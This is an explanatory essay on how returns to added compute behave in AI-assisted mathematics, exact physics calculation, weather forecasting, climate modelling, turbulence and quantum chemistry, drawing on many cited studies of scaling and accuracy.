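OpenAI's October model at least partly solved about 9% of the problems it tried. If every problem had the same 9% chance on each attempt, the model would solve about 91% of them within 25 attempts. In practice it would solve far fewer, because some problems are easy for it and others are nearly impossible.

This spread in difficulty can produce the log-linear returns seen in other fields. A problem with success rate p tends to be solved after about 1/p attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore mostly solves problems with success rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the next tenfold increase mostly solves those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the problems are spread evenly across these ranges, each tenfold increase solves the same number of new ones.

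*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how the share of problems solved grows with the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that act as the checker, one model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. On several tasks, the share solved rose roughly log-linearly with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic checker, choosing the most common answer or the one a learned scoring model rated highest stopped helping after a few hundred attempts. These models were much weaker than today's, so the slopes may have changed, but a stronger model would still need a checker to pick out the correct answer from its attempts.

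For research mathematics, OpenAI has disclosed compute figures for separate results, but not a curve showing how results change with added compute. The Navier–Stokes proof used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result. The two efforts also differed in how agents worked together, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to how much more compute a very hard problem needs.

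Extra attempts help much less with long arguments. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The whole proof then succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a 40-step proof about once in a trillion. If a better model gets each step right 80% of the time, the 20-step proof succeeds about once in 87 attempts. The old model would need about 12,000 times as many attempts to match that. This is one reason to expect better models to matter more than larger searches on the hardest problems.

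Checking each step separately also greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. If the model can confirm one step before starting the next, 20 steps that each succeed half the time take about 40 attempts in total. Lean makes this partly possible because it can verify an intermediate theorem before the rest of the proof exists. But it confirms only that the theorem is true, not that it will help prove the final result. Mathematicians had already published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude formalized it, but for an open problem, a person or a model has to guess which intermediate theorems will lead to a proof.

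### Questions that nobody has stated formally

A proof assistant can only check a proof of a formally stated theorem, so someone has to write the statement first and get it right. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, but it already has a formal statement in Lean's Mathlib library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it, along with the theory of the zeta function, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement takes a few lines of code but depends on many earlier definitions.

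If a formal statement contains a mistake, a valid proof can end up proving the wrong theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the accepted statement, which number theorists had already vetted, in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after OpenAI's October release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in its Lean proofs matched the original problems. Experts need time to compare hundreds of statements with the literature, and it isn't obvious that more compute can replace their work.

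Other ordinary mathematical questions, such as "what is the right definition?" and "why is this theorem true?", have no agreed formal version, so Lean cannot check the answers.

### Exact calculation in other sciences

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalize to "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says these methods might not reach far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Physics and cryptography offer some evidence that they reach at least a little further.

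von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from theoretical physics. The task was to calculate how particles scatter in a simplified theory to nine loops, where each additional loop makes the calculation more precise and much harder. Von Hippel, a former physicist, chose it because researchers knew how to do it in principle but the computation seemed out of reach. Claude did it within about a month.

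In cryptography, Claude Mythos produced an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme and an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, as Green (2026) reports in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. An attack that recovers a secret key is easy to check, because anyone can try the key. But some attacks require too much computation to run, so people have to check the mathematical argument instead.

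Physicist Matthew Schwartz built a more general set of tools for exact calculation, described in *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026). Claude chooses the method, runs the programs, and writes new ones where none exist. The programs compute every number, so no result depends on the model's judgment. For some integrals in particle physics, they calculate the value to hundreds of digits and then search for an exact formula made of known constants. If there are 10^30 possible formulas, the chance that any wrong one agrees with the value to 200 digits is about 10^-170, so a match is overwhelming evidence that the formula is correct.

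The tools can also prove that a search of a finite set of cases missed nothing, or put a guaranteed limit on rounding error. They are useful far outside physics. For example, biologists comparing possible evolutionary trees need the same mathematical kind of integrals as particle physicists, which they usually estimate by random sampling.

### Correct answers and important ones

The new 3SUM algorithm is correct but has little practical use. It lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of n^0.0008, ignoring constant overheads. For a list of a billion numbers, that is a gain of less than 2%, and doubling the speed would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. The result matters because it overturns an assumption on which many other results depended. Known methods for converting one problem into another also extend the improvement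 to many other problems.

Similarly, mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so much of the hoped-for value of a proof lay in its methods. Terence Tao, quoted by Williams, said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them probably requires new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may contain both, but its length and rough state make this hard to judge. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling the attempt an "unreadable travesty of slop".

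Schwartz found the same gap in smaller calculations. Schwartz's *Vibe physics* describes an earlier project in which Claude produced a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, using 36 million tokens and more than 110 drafts. Claude was sloppy enough that Schwartz considered an expert essential for judging the work's accuracy. With BootLoops, the programs did most of that checking. Claude then found uses for the tools in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. According to the introduction to Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026), many of these connections were at first correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz had to bring in experts from each field to steer the calculations towards questions that their colleagues cared about.

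## Weather forecasting

More compute allows a more detailed weather forecast, but its accuracy also depends on how well observations describe the current atmosphere and how fast small errors grow. A forecasting centre also can't generate a thousand forecasts and keep the right one, as an AI system can with proofs, because nobody can check a forecast until the weather arrives.

### How a numerical forecast works

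A numerical forecast starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere, which the model divides into boxes. For each box, a computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the system then running at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its highest-resolution model had two million columns of boxes and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to reach ten days ahead, or nearly three billion column updates per forecast.

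Many important processes, such as the air currents inside a thundercloud, are smaller than a box in the model's grid, so the model estimates their average effect with simplified formulas called parameterizations. A finer grid doesn't necessarily remove the errors in these formulas. Some of the formulas work badly when the boxes are small enough to capture part of a storm system but not all of it.

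The model also needs a starting value for every box. ECMWF used about ten million observations a day in 2015, but observations contain errors and leave large gaps. Data assimilation combines the observations with a short forecast made from the previous starting state. It adjusts the starting state until the short forecast fits the observations from a 12-hour window as closely as their expected errors justify. This took around 100 iterations of the model.

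Some uncertainty always remains, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts, each with small changes to the starting state and to the model's physics. If it rains in 40 of the 50, the chance of rain is about 80%.

### The cost and value of a finer grid

Halving the width of a weather model's grid boxes quadruples their number and requires halving the time step. The amount of computation therefore grows eightfold, or sixteenfold if the number of vertical layers also doubles.

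ECMWF's grid boxes were 210 km wide in 1979 and 16 km wide by the mid-2010s, according to ECMWF's *Forty years of advancing global numerical weather prediction*. In March 2016 they shrank to 9 km. Going from 210 km to 9 km requires about 13,000 times as much computation, even without extra vertical layers. Wedi (2014), in *Increasing horizontal resolution in numerical weather prediction and climate simulations*, reports that resolution doubled every eight years. Bauer and colleagues report that computing power grew about tenfold every five years, which is 40-fold in eight years. Doubling the resolution required only an eightfold increase, so much of the added computing power was available for ensembles, data assimilation and more detailed physics.

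Forecasts gained about one day of lead time per decade. Bauer and colleagues found that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. At a hundredfold increase in compute per decade, that is about half a day for each tenfold increase, a log-linear return like the one in NOAA's temperature forecasts.

Added computation accounts for only part of that half-day gain. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were clearly worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere but caught up around 1999, when better assimilation methods let forecasters make full use of satellite data. Bauer and colleagues say it is hard to divide the overall gain among models, assimilation and observations, because each helps the others. For example, a more accurate model produces short forecasts that are closer to the observations, so the assimilation can use more of those observations.

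The move from a 16 km to a 9 km grid tripled the number of grid points and required nearly six times as much computation, assuming that computation grows with the cube of the resolution. Together with other changes made at the same time, it extended the range of skilful forecasts in Europe by up to half a day, according to ECMWF's *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution*.

ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011, without changing the forecast grid. According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, the changes included assimilating temperatures measured two metres above the ground and varying the model's physics across the ensemble in a new way. ECMWF's advisory committee also credited a finer grid in the ensemble used for assimilation, so compute played some part.

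Missing observations can degrade a forecast at any grid resolution. Bauer and colleagues trace a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When researchers reran the forecast and kept that region close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

Finer grids still seem to improve forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier note that an experimental 4.4 km version of ECMWF's model scores higher than the 9 km version. It takes roughly nine times as much computation as the 9 km version, and a 1 km version would take about 730 times as much. Wedi warns that simply refining the grid will soon become unaffordable and may not improve forecasts, partly because errors in small storms grow quickly and can spread to larger scales.

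### Chaos and the two-week limit

Suppose that a small error in the starting state doubles every T days. After t days, an initial error e0 has become

e(t) = e0 × 2^(t/T)

If the initial error is e0 and errors double every T days, the error reaches E, the level at which the forecast is useless, after T × log2(E/e0) days. If T is two days, halving the initial error adds two days of useful forecast, and a tenfold reduction adds 6.6. The same proportional improvement always adds the same number of days, so there is no final limit, though each further day takes more computation. This is one reason to expect log-linear returns in weather forecasting. Historically, each tenfold increase in compute has added half a day, which is equivalent to cutting the initial error by about 16% if errors double every two days.

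The outlook is worse if smaller errors double faster. An error in the position of a large storm system grows over days, but an error in a single gust or cloud can grow much faster and then disturb its surroundings. Suppose that the first halving of the initial error buys two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on. The total gain is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 days

however many halvings there are. In that case even near-perfect instruments and unlimited compute can't push the forecast past a fixed horizon. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded chaos theory, proposed this mechanism in 1969.

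The usual estimate of the forecast horizon is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model and extrapolated from that rate. Later estimates are a little longer. In one study, cutting today's initial errors tenfold extended useful forecasts for the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations of two nearly identical atmospheres, the differences between them stop growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

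Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They used a coarse version of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind that takes two recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. For each of 732 starting times, two on every day of 2020, they ran a forecast and compared it with the actual weather. They then calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted all the values to reduce it, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the starting state.

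The adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error at ten days than forecasts from the original starting states, and the reduction was at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days of weather. Errors at day 15 then matched those of ordinary forecasts at day 5. By a common standard, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they beat the unadjusted forecasts by a statistically significant margin until day 33.

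These were hindcasts, or forecasts of weather that has already happened. The method has to fit the weather that occurred, which isn't known when making a real forecast. Reusing old corrections helps little. The corrections for temperature and wind lose most of their resemblance to one another within a day or two, and adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%.

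Some of the improvement also comes from offsetting GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different learned model, squared error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so the 21% probably understates how much the adjustments corrected real errors in the starting states. Even so, the 33-day result depends partly on the use of GraphCast.

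Precision is another obstacle. In GraphCast, a small difference between two starting states shrinks for about three days and then doubles roughly once a day, which makes it 17 million times larger by day 27 than on day 3. Vonich and Hakim needed double-precision arithmetic to adjust forecasts beyond 14 days, and no network of weather instruments comes near that accuracy.

Vonich and Hakim argue that the real atmosphere must be predictable for at least this long at large scales, since their forecasts followed real weather and not a simulation. If so, small-scale errors may affect the large scales less than Lorenz's mechanism assumes. Experiments with GraphCast can't settle this, because its grid boxes are about 110 km wide and leave out the small, fast-growing disturbances. The hindcasts show that GraphCast can track the weather for a month from some starting states, but it is much less clear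 that anyone could find such a state in time to make a forecast.

### Learned models

GraphCast and its competitors contain no equations of motion. Their developers train them on ERA5, an archive that ECMWF made by applying one assimilation system to decades of observations. The commonly used version of ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere every hour since 1979 on a grid of about 28 km. A snapshot with 71 variables contains about 74 million numbers. In training, the model takes one snapshot and predicts the one six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeats this step 40 times, using each prediction as the input for the next.

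Once trained, these models need very little computation to produce a forecast. A 204-million-parameter model from *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) produces a ten-day forecast in 32 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), went into operation in February 2025, and a 51-member ensemble version followed in July. According to ECMWF (2025), the ensemble version runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

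AIFS is also more accurate on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5–15% lower than the physics model's in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, Haiden and Chevallier equate the improvement to a half to full day of extra warning. At the historical rate of a day per decade, physics-based forecasting would have needed roughly five to ten years to gain as much.

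The physics model is still better at some things. AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately but makes the storms too weak. AIFS uses a 31 km grid, and ECMWF calls its physics model, which uses a 9 km grid, indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day, adding ocean waves and snow cover to AIFS (ECMWF, 2026).

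Models predict storms that are too weak partly because of how developers measure error. When a storm's future position is uncertain, a model can minimise its average squared error by predicting a weaker storm smeared across all the likely places. Subramanian and colleagues showed this by finishing the training of one model in two ways. Training on forecasts of several steps lowered the error but blurred the fine detail, which can make the forecast of a storm less useful. Training with a score that rewarded realistic detail kept the forecast sharp and left the error about the same.

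AIFS also depends on the physics model for its starting state. When ECMWF upgraded the physics model, the soil moisture in the starting states changed, which caused AIFS to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF's staff nicknamed these blobs "rain pox" (ECMWF, 2026). The small amount of computation needed to run AIFS therefore doesn't include the physics-based assimilation it relies on every day or the decades of work behind ERA5.

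When each forecast takes little compute, forecasters can run much larger ensembles, but the gain from extra members seems small. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests with GraphCast, ensembles of 10 scored only 2–5% worse on a standard measure of probability forecasts than ensembles of 50, which took five times the compute. Average scores are a poor guide to performance on rare events, though, and larger ensembles may help more there.

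### Two studies of scaling

In 2026, two groups measured how learned weather models improve with more training, and their results seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found that more data steadily improved every model they tried, while Subramanian and colleagues found steady gains over a thousandfold range of compute, followed by signs that the gains were running out.

Yu and colleagues trained five existing designs on ERA5 in many sizes, at a cost of more than 430,000 GPU hours. They fitted the curve

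L = αD^(-β)

where L is the squared error of a six-hour forecast and D is the amount of data the model has processed. The exponent β was 0.51 for Microsoft's Aurora, 0.46 for AIFS, 0.43 for Pangu-Weather, 0.36 for GraphCast and 0.34 for SFNO, a design based on waves on a sphere. With β at 0.51, ten times the data cuts the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and with β at 0.34 by a factor of 2.2. In ordinary units such as degrees, the typical error falls by the square root of these, or 1.8 and 1.5.

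Subramanian and colleagues trained a standard transformer in 15 sizes, from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters. For each compute budget from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP, they looked for the best split between model size and training length. The lowest squared error at each budget followed a power law with an exponent of 0.217, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 39%. This exponent is far larger than the 0.05 reported for language models in the 2020 scaling-law paper, though the two exponents describe different kinds of error.

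The choice of design mattered too. The 204-million-parameter model roughly matched GraphCast's accuracy with about a twelfth of the training compute.

Subramanian and colleagues then used their power law to plan two larger runs, but neither achieved an error as low as predicted. The trend figures below are approximate because they extrapolate from the team's result at 3 × 10^19 FLOP using the exponent of 0.217.

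| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Passes through the training data | Squared error on the trend | Squared error measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^19 | 115 million | 2 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 385 million | 6 | 0.0041 | about 0.005 |
| 2.25 × 10^21 | 1.24 billion | 14 | 0.0027 | about 0.005 |

The last step multiplied compute by 7.5 but brought almost no improvement, most likely because the model had too little data. Error on the training years kept falling almost as predicted, while error on a year held back for testing levelled off, as happens when a model starts to memorise its examples. Settings that discourage memorising narrowed the gap between the two errors, but error on the test year levelled off slightly higher, at about 0.006. Subramanian and colleagues can't rule out that better tuning would have helped, and two runs of one design are weak evidence of a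 general limit.

The two studies are mostly consistent once the units are clear. Yu and colleagues use D for the number of samples a model processes during training, not the size of the archive. According to Subramanian and colleagues, those runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, before completing a full pass through the data, so every sample was new to the model. The levelling-off appeared at 300 or more times that compute, after several passes. Training on ten times as many new samples can therefore cut the squared error threefold, but making ten times as many passes over the same samples might reduce it very little.

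Their slopes are also similar. Subramanian and colleagues found that the best number of samples grows as compute to the power 0.431. Dividing 0.217 by 0.431 gives an exponent of 0.50 per sample, near the top of the range from 0.34 to 0.51. The match is only rough, because Subramanian and colleagues' models also grew as compute increased, whereas Yu and colleagues fitted each model size separately.

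The studies differ on how to spend a larger budget. Yu and colleagues recommend putting most of it into more data and making networks wider rather than deeper. Subramanian and colleagues found that model size should grow slightly faster than the number of samples, and they slightly favored depth. The smaller range of compute in the first study may explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

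The limit that chaos sets on forecasting probably doesn't explain the plateau, because the plateau already appears in forecasts only six hours ahead. Money isn't the obstacle either, since the largest run took 64 GPUs a little over three days and used about one nine-thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. More weather data would be harder to get. The training set covered 38 years, so at one new snapshot an hour it would take another 38 years to double. Subramanian and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of Earth science data, but they haven't yet tested whether that would end the plateau.

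## Climate, turbulence and quantum chemistry

Climate scientists, fluid engineers and chemists can generate new data at any time by solving equations they already know, whereas weather modellers have to wait for new observations. But the computation needed for a solution grows much faster than the size or detail of what they simulate.

### What ten times the compute buys

If cost grows as size to the power p, ten times the compute allows a problem 10^(1/p) times larger.

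The computation needed to simulate a turbulent flow depends on its Reynolds number, Re, which is the flow's speed times its width, divided by the fluid's viscosity. A higher Reynolds number means a wider range of eddy sizes. Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, explain that the ratio of the largest eddy size to the smallest grows as Re^(3/4), so a three-dimensional grid that captures every eddy needs about Re^(9/4) points. The time step must shrink with the grid spacing, which adds another factor of Re^(3/4), so the total computation grows as Re^3. Reynolds numbers are around 10^6 in turbines and 10^10 in the atmosphere. By this rule, simulating every eddy in the atmosphere would take about a trillion times as much computation as doing so in a turbine.

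In chemistry, the size of a problem is the number of electrons, N. The Schrödinger equation determines how strongly the electrons hold a molecule together, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with N, so chemists use approximations. Coupled cluster, the usual standard for accuracy, requires computation that grows as N^7. Density functional theory (DFT) is less accurate but far more widely used. Its computation grows as N^3 in the simpler versions and as N^4 or more in the better ones, according to Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*.

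| Calculation | Cost grows as | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence with every eddy | Re^3 | 2.15 times the Reynolds number |
| Simpler DFT | N^3 | 2.15 times as many electrons |
| Better DFT | N^4 | 1.78 times as many electrons |
| Coupled cluster | N^7 | 1.39 times as many electrons |
| Exact solution, if each electron doubles the cost | 2^N | about 3 more electrons |

Engineers and climate modellers, like weather forecasters, usually approximate the small motions with simplified formulas instead of computing them directly. Beyond some point, errors in those formulas limit accuracy more than the size of the computer does.

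### Fifty years of climate sensitivity

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) compares later estimates with Charney's. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave the same range, but attached a probability to it.

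| Assessment | Range | Chance that the range is right |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | not stated |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | at least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9 °C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0 °C | at least 66% |

In 2021, the IPCC's best estimate of the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO₂ was 3 °C, with a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. Its "likely" range was half as wide as in 2013.

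*Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* (2026) points out that 40 years of ever-larger simulations have not reduced the disagreement between climate models about climate sensitivity or the role of clouds. The models used for the 2021 IPCC report disagreed more than earlier generations had about the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year. In some models it is above 2.4 °C, while Boardman, Clarke and colleagues estimate about 1.8 °C from observations that include the record warmth of 2023 and 2024.

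Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence: how individual processes such as cloud formation respond to warming, how much the Earth has warmed since industrialisation, and how temperatures changed in the distant past. A sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of them. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C was how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age.

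Combining evidence helps because each source rules out different values. Averaging three independent estimates with the same standard error reduces that error by 42%, to 1/√3 of its original size. Sherwood and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian calculation, in which they measured how well each possible climate sensitivity fits each kind of evidence and multiplied the results for each sensitivity.

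The result assumes that the three kinds of evidence are largely independent, but they are not entirely so. Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to help interpret all three, so an error in the models could affect every estimate in the same direction. When they varied their assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C, noticeably wider than the headline range. Evidence from past climates also needs correcting for differences in geography. Cooper et al. (2026) explain in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming* that ice sheets and vegetation altered the geographic pattern of warming, so past climates may have responded differently from today's.

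Compute did help indirectly. For example, researchers used models to show that twentieth-century warming could have been fairly weak even if climate sensitivity is high, which kept them from drawing overly strong conclusions from the historical record. This use of models differs from building a bigger one to estimate sensitivity directly.

Observations have continued to constrain the lower end of the estimated range for climate sensitivity. Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* reports that models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C fail to reproduce the satellite-measured trend in the Earth's energy balance.

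### Why clouds are hard

A doubling of carbon dioxide initially traps about 4 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it sheds that much extra energy, so

S = 4 / λ

where S is the sensitivity and λ is the extra energy lost per square metre for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.3, S is 3.1 °C. Lowering λ by 0.3 raises S to 4.0 °C, and raising it by 0.3 lowers S to 2.5 °C. A modest error in how clouds respond to warming can therefore move the answer across most of the IPCC's likely range.

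Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and the balance depends on their height, thickness and extent. In *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026) used observed relationships between clouds and their surroundings to estimate the net effect. They found that clouds amplify warming, and their analysis suggests a somewhat higher climate sensitivity.

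A finer grid could replace some of the simplified cloud formulas with direct calculation. Models with grids below 5 km already calculate large thunderstorms this way, and they reproduce extreme rainfall and its daily timing better than coarser models, according to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026). The European nextGEMS project has shown that 30-year simulations that include an ocean are feasible with grids of 5 to 10 km.

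Longer runs still take a lot of computing time. To estimate a model's sensitivity, researchers usually quadruple its carbon dioxide, simulate 150 years, extrapolate to the warming at which energy gains and losses balance, and halve it to get the figure for one doubling. SCREAM, an atmosphere model with a 3.3 km grid, simulated 419.5 days per day of computing on 8,192 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. At that speed, 150 years would take about 130 days, not counting the time needed to simulate an ocean or repeat the run with different cloud formulas.

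Even a 3.3 km grid is far too coarse for the low clouds that cover much of the ocean, where the important air currents can be less than a few hundred metres across. If compute grows as the cube of the resolution, reaching 100 metres would take about 36,000 times as much. *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics* questions whether kilometre grids are the right target. If cloud patterns look similar at every scale, one kilometre is not a special threshold, and better formulas might improve models more than finer grids would. This similarity is a hypothesis, but the lack of convergence over 40 years makes it hard to dismiss.

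### Learned climate models

Learned models make long climate runs fast. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to step the atmosphere forward six hours at a time, which simulates about 1,500 years per day. It would finish a 150-year run in under two and a half hours, but its grid is coarse, with boxes about 110 km wide.

ACE2 reproduces the atmosphere's response to El Niño and the warming of the past 80 years. But when Watt-Meyer and colleagues changed sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic. A likely reason is that the two rose together in the historical training data, which made their effects hard to tell apart. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) uses simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model in which researchers can set the two independently. An emulator trained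 on these simulations can learn their separate effects, but it also learns SHiELD's representation of clouds, including any errors.

The first systematic comparison of such models, *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), follows the design of a standard test of physics-based models. Each learned model simulates the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures. Several models reproduced the main features of the period. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls success on this test necessary but not sufficient, because a useful climate model must also respond correctly to conditions outside its training data. The test can't measure climate sensitivity, because it supplies the ocean temperatures that a model would have to predict in a sensitivity experiment.

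*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) describes a case in which emulators match the temperature extremes of the physics-based models they copy but lose the lasting influence of conditions on land. So far, learned models have greatly reduced the computation needed for climate simulation but have not narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity.

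### Do learned solvers beat standard ones?

Many papers report that learned models solve the equations of fluid flow tens or thousands of times faster than standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how fair those comparisons were. Of the 82 papers they found that compared speeds, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. In 60 of those 76 (79%), they judged the comparison unfair to the standard method.

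Some papers compared the running time of a rough learned solution with that of a very accurate standard one. Standard solvers also run much faster on a coarser grid, so a fair comparison requires equal accuracy or equal running time. Other papers used a standard method as the baseline that was slow for the problem.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, which performed better in seven. One claimed 1,000-fold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and another became a tenfold slowdown. A learned solver that had seemed up to 80 times faster was slightly slower.

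McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers tend to omit unfavorable results. Of the papers claiming to outperform standard solvers, 80% mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Only 8% did so among 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method the two consider clearly slower than standard solvers.

Two specialists arrived at the 79% figure by judging papers available by April 2023. Their review covered fluid equations but not weather or climate, so it is not evidence against the learned weather models that forecasting centres now use. A weak comparison also doesn't prove that a learned solver is useless, since the learned solver still performed better in three of the ten reruns.

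Later work has mostly supported the criticism. Biferale and Buzzicotti endorse it in their 2026 review. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) finds that the choice of standard method also affects speed claims in the design of structures, though it warns against comparing its results directly with the 79%.

Training costs can erase a real speed advantage as well. If training costs T, and each solution costs c1 with the standard solver and c2 with the learned one, the learned solver pays off only after

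n = T / (c1 − c2)

solutions. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) retested one published solver and found that it never paid off when the timing included the whole process. Counting only the neural network's own calculation, it would have needed about 16 million solutions. Its squared errors were also 2 to 40 times higher than the original paper reported on every non-trivial problem.

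Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers*, fitted the unknown coefficients in a standard solver instead of training a general neural network. On simple equations for flow and diffusion, this cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100. The comparison favours the fitted solver, because it starts with the right family of equations and some of the test data came from the same kind of solver. Still, the result shows how much accuracy researchers can lose by training a network to learn equations they already know.

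Three-dimensional turbulence is a harder test than most of these problems. Biferale and Buzzicotti argue that success on smooth two-dimensional flows, a common benchmark, is little evidence that a method will work on it. One snapshot of even a moderately turbulent flow takes billions of numbers to describe, and nobody has thousands of independent snapshots for training. Rare events also matter, including particle accelerations 50 or 60 standard deviations from the average. Training to minimise average squared error mostly rewards getting the large eddies right, so a generated flow can look realistic while missing those events. Biferale and Buzzicotti consider solving the Navier–Stokes equations the only fully reliable method for a complete three-dimensional flow at this scale. OpenAI's proof that solutions of those equations can break down does not reduce the computation needed to solve them.

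### Learned atomic models

Chemists often have to calculate the forces on each atom at thousands or millions of simulation steps. DFT can take hours per step. A learned atomic model takes less than a second to predict the atoms' total energy from their positions and types, and it obtains the forces from how that energy changes as each atom moves.

*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of these models, trained at Meta on about half a billion structures with energies and forces from DFT. The data include OMat24, which covers inorganic materials, and OMol25, which covers molecules. Each atom exchanges information only with neighbours within 6 ångströms (0.6 billionths of a metre), so the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Going from 100 atoms to 1,000 takes about 10 times as much computation, compared with 1,000 times for DFT.

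This makes long simulations possible, but their length is still limited. The small UMA model can simulate 1,000 atoms for 1.4 nanoseconds per day on one GPU. At that rate, a microsecond would take almost two years, and adding processors doesn't help much because the steps have to be computed in order.

Wood and colleagues found log-linear returns in training runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and used that trend to plan runs of around 10^22. At the larger scale, more than two or three passes through the data led to overfitting, much as in the weather models. Their largest model did worse than expected on a test of complex alloys. On a popular benchmark for predicting which materials are stable, small and large versions scored so similarly that Wood and colleagues doubt larger ones would do better.

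They also list rough targets for the accuracy chemists need. The table gives average errors in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) for two later versions. The small model uses about 6 million parameters for any one structure, and the medium model uses about 50 million.

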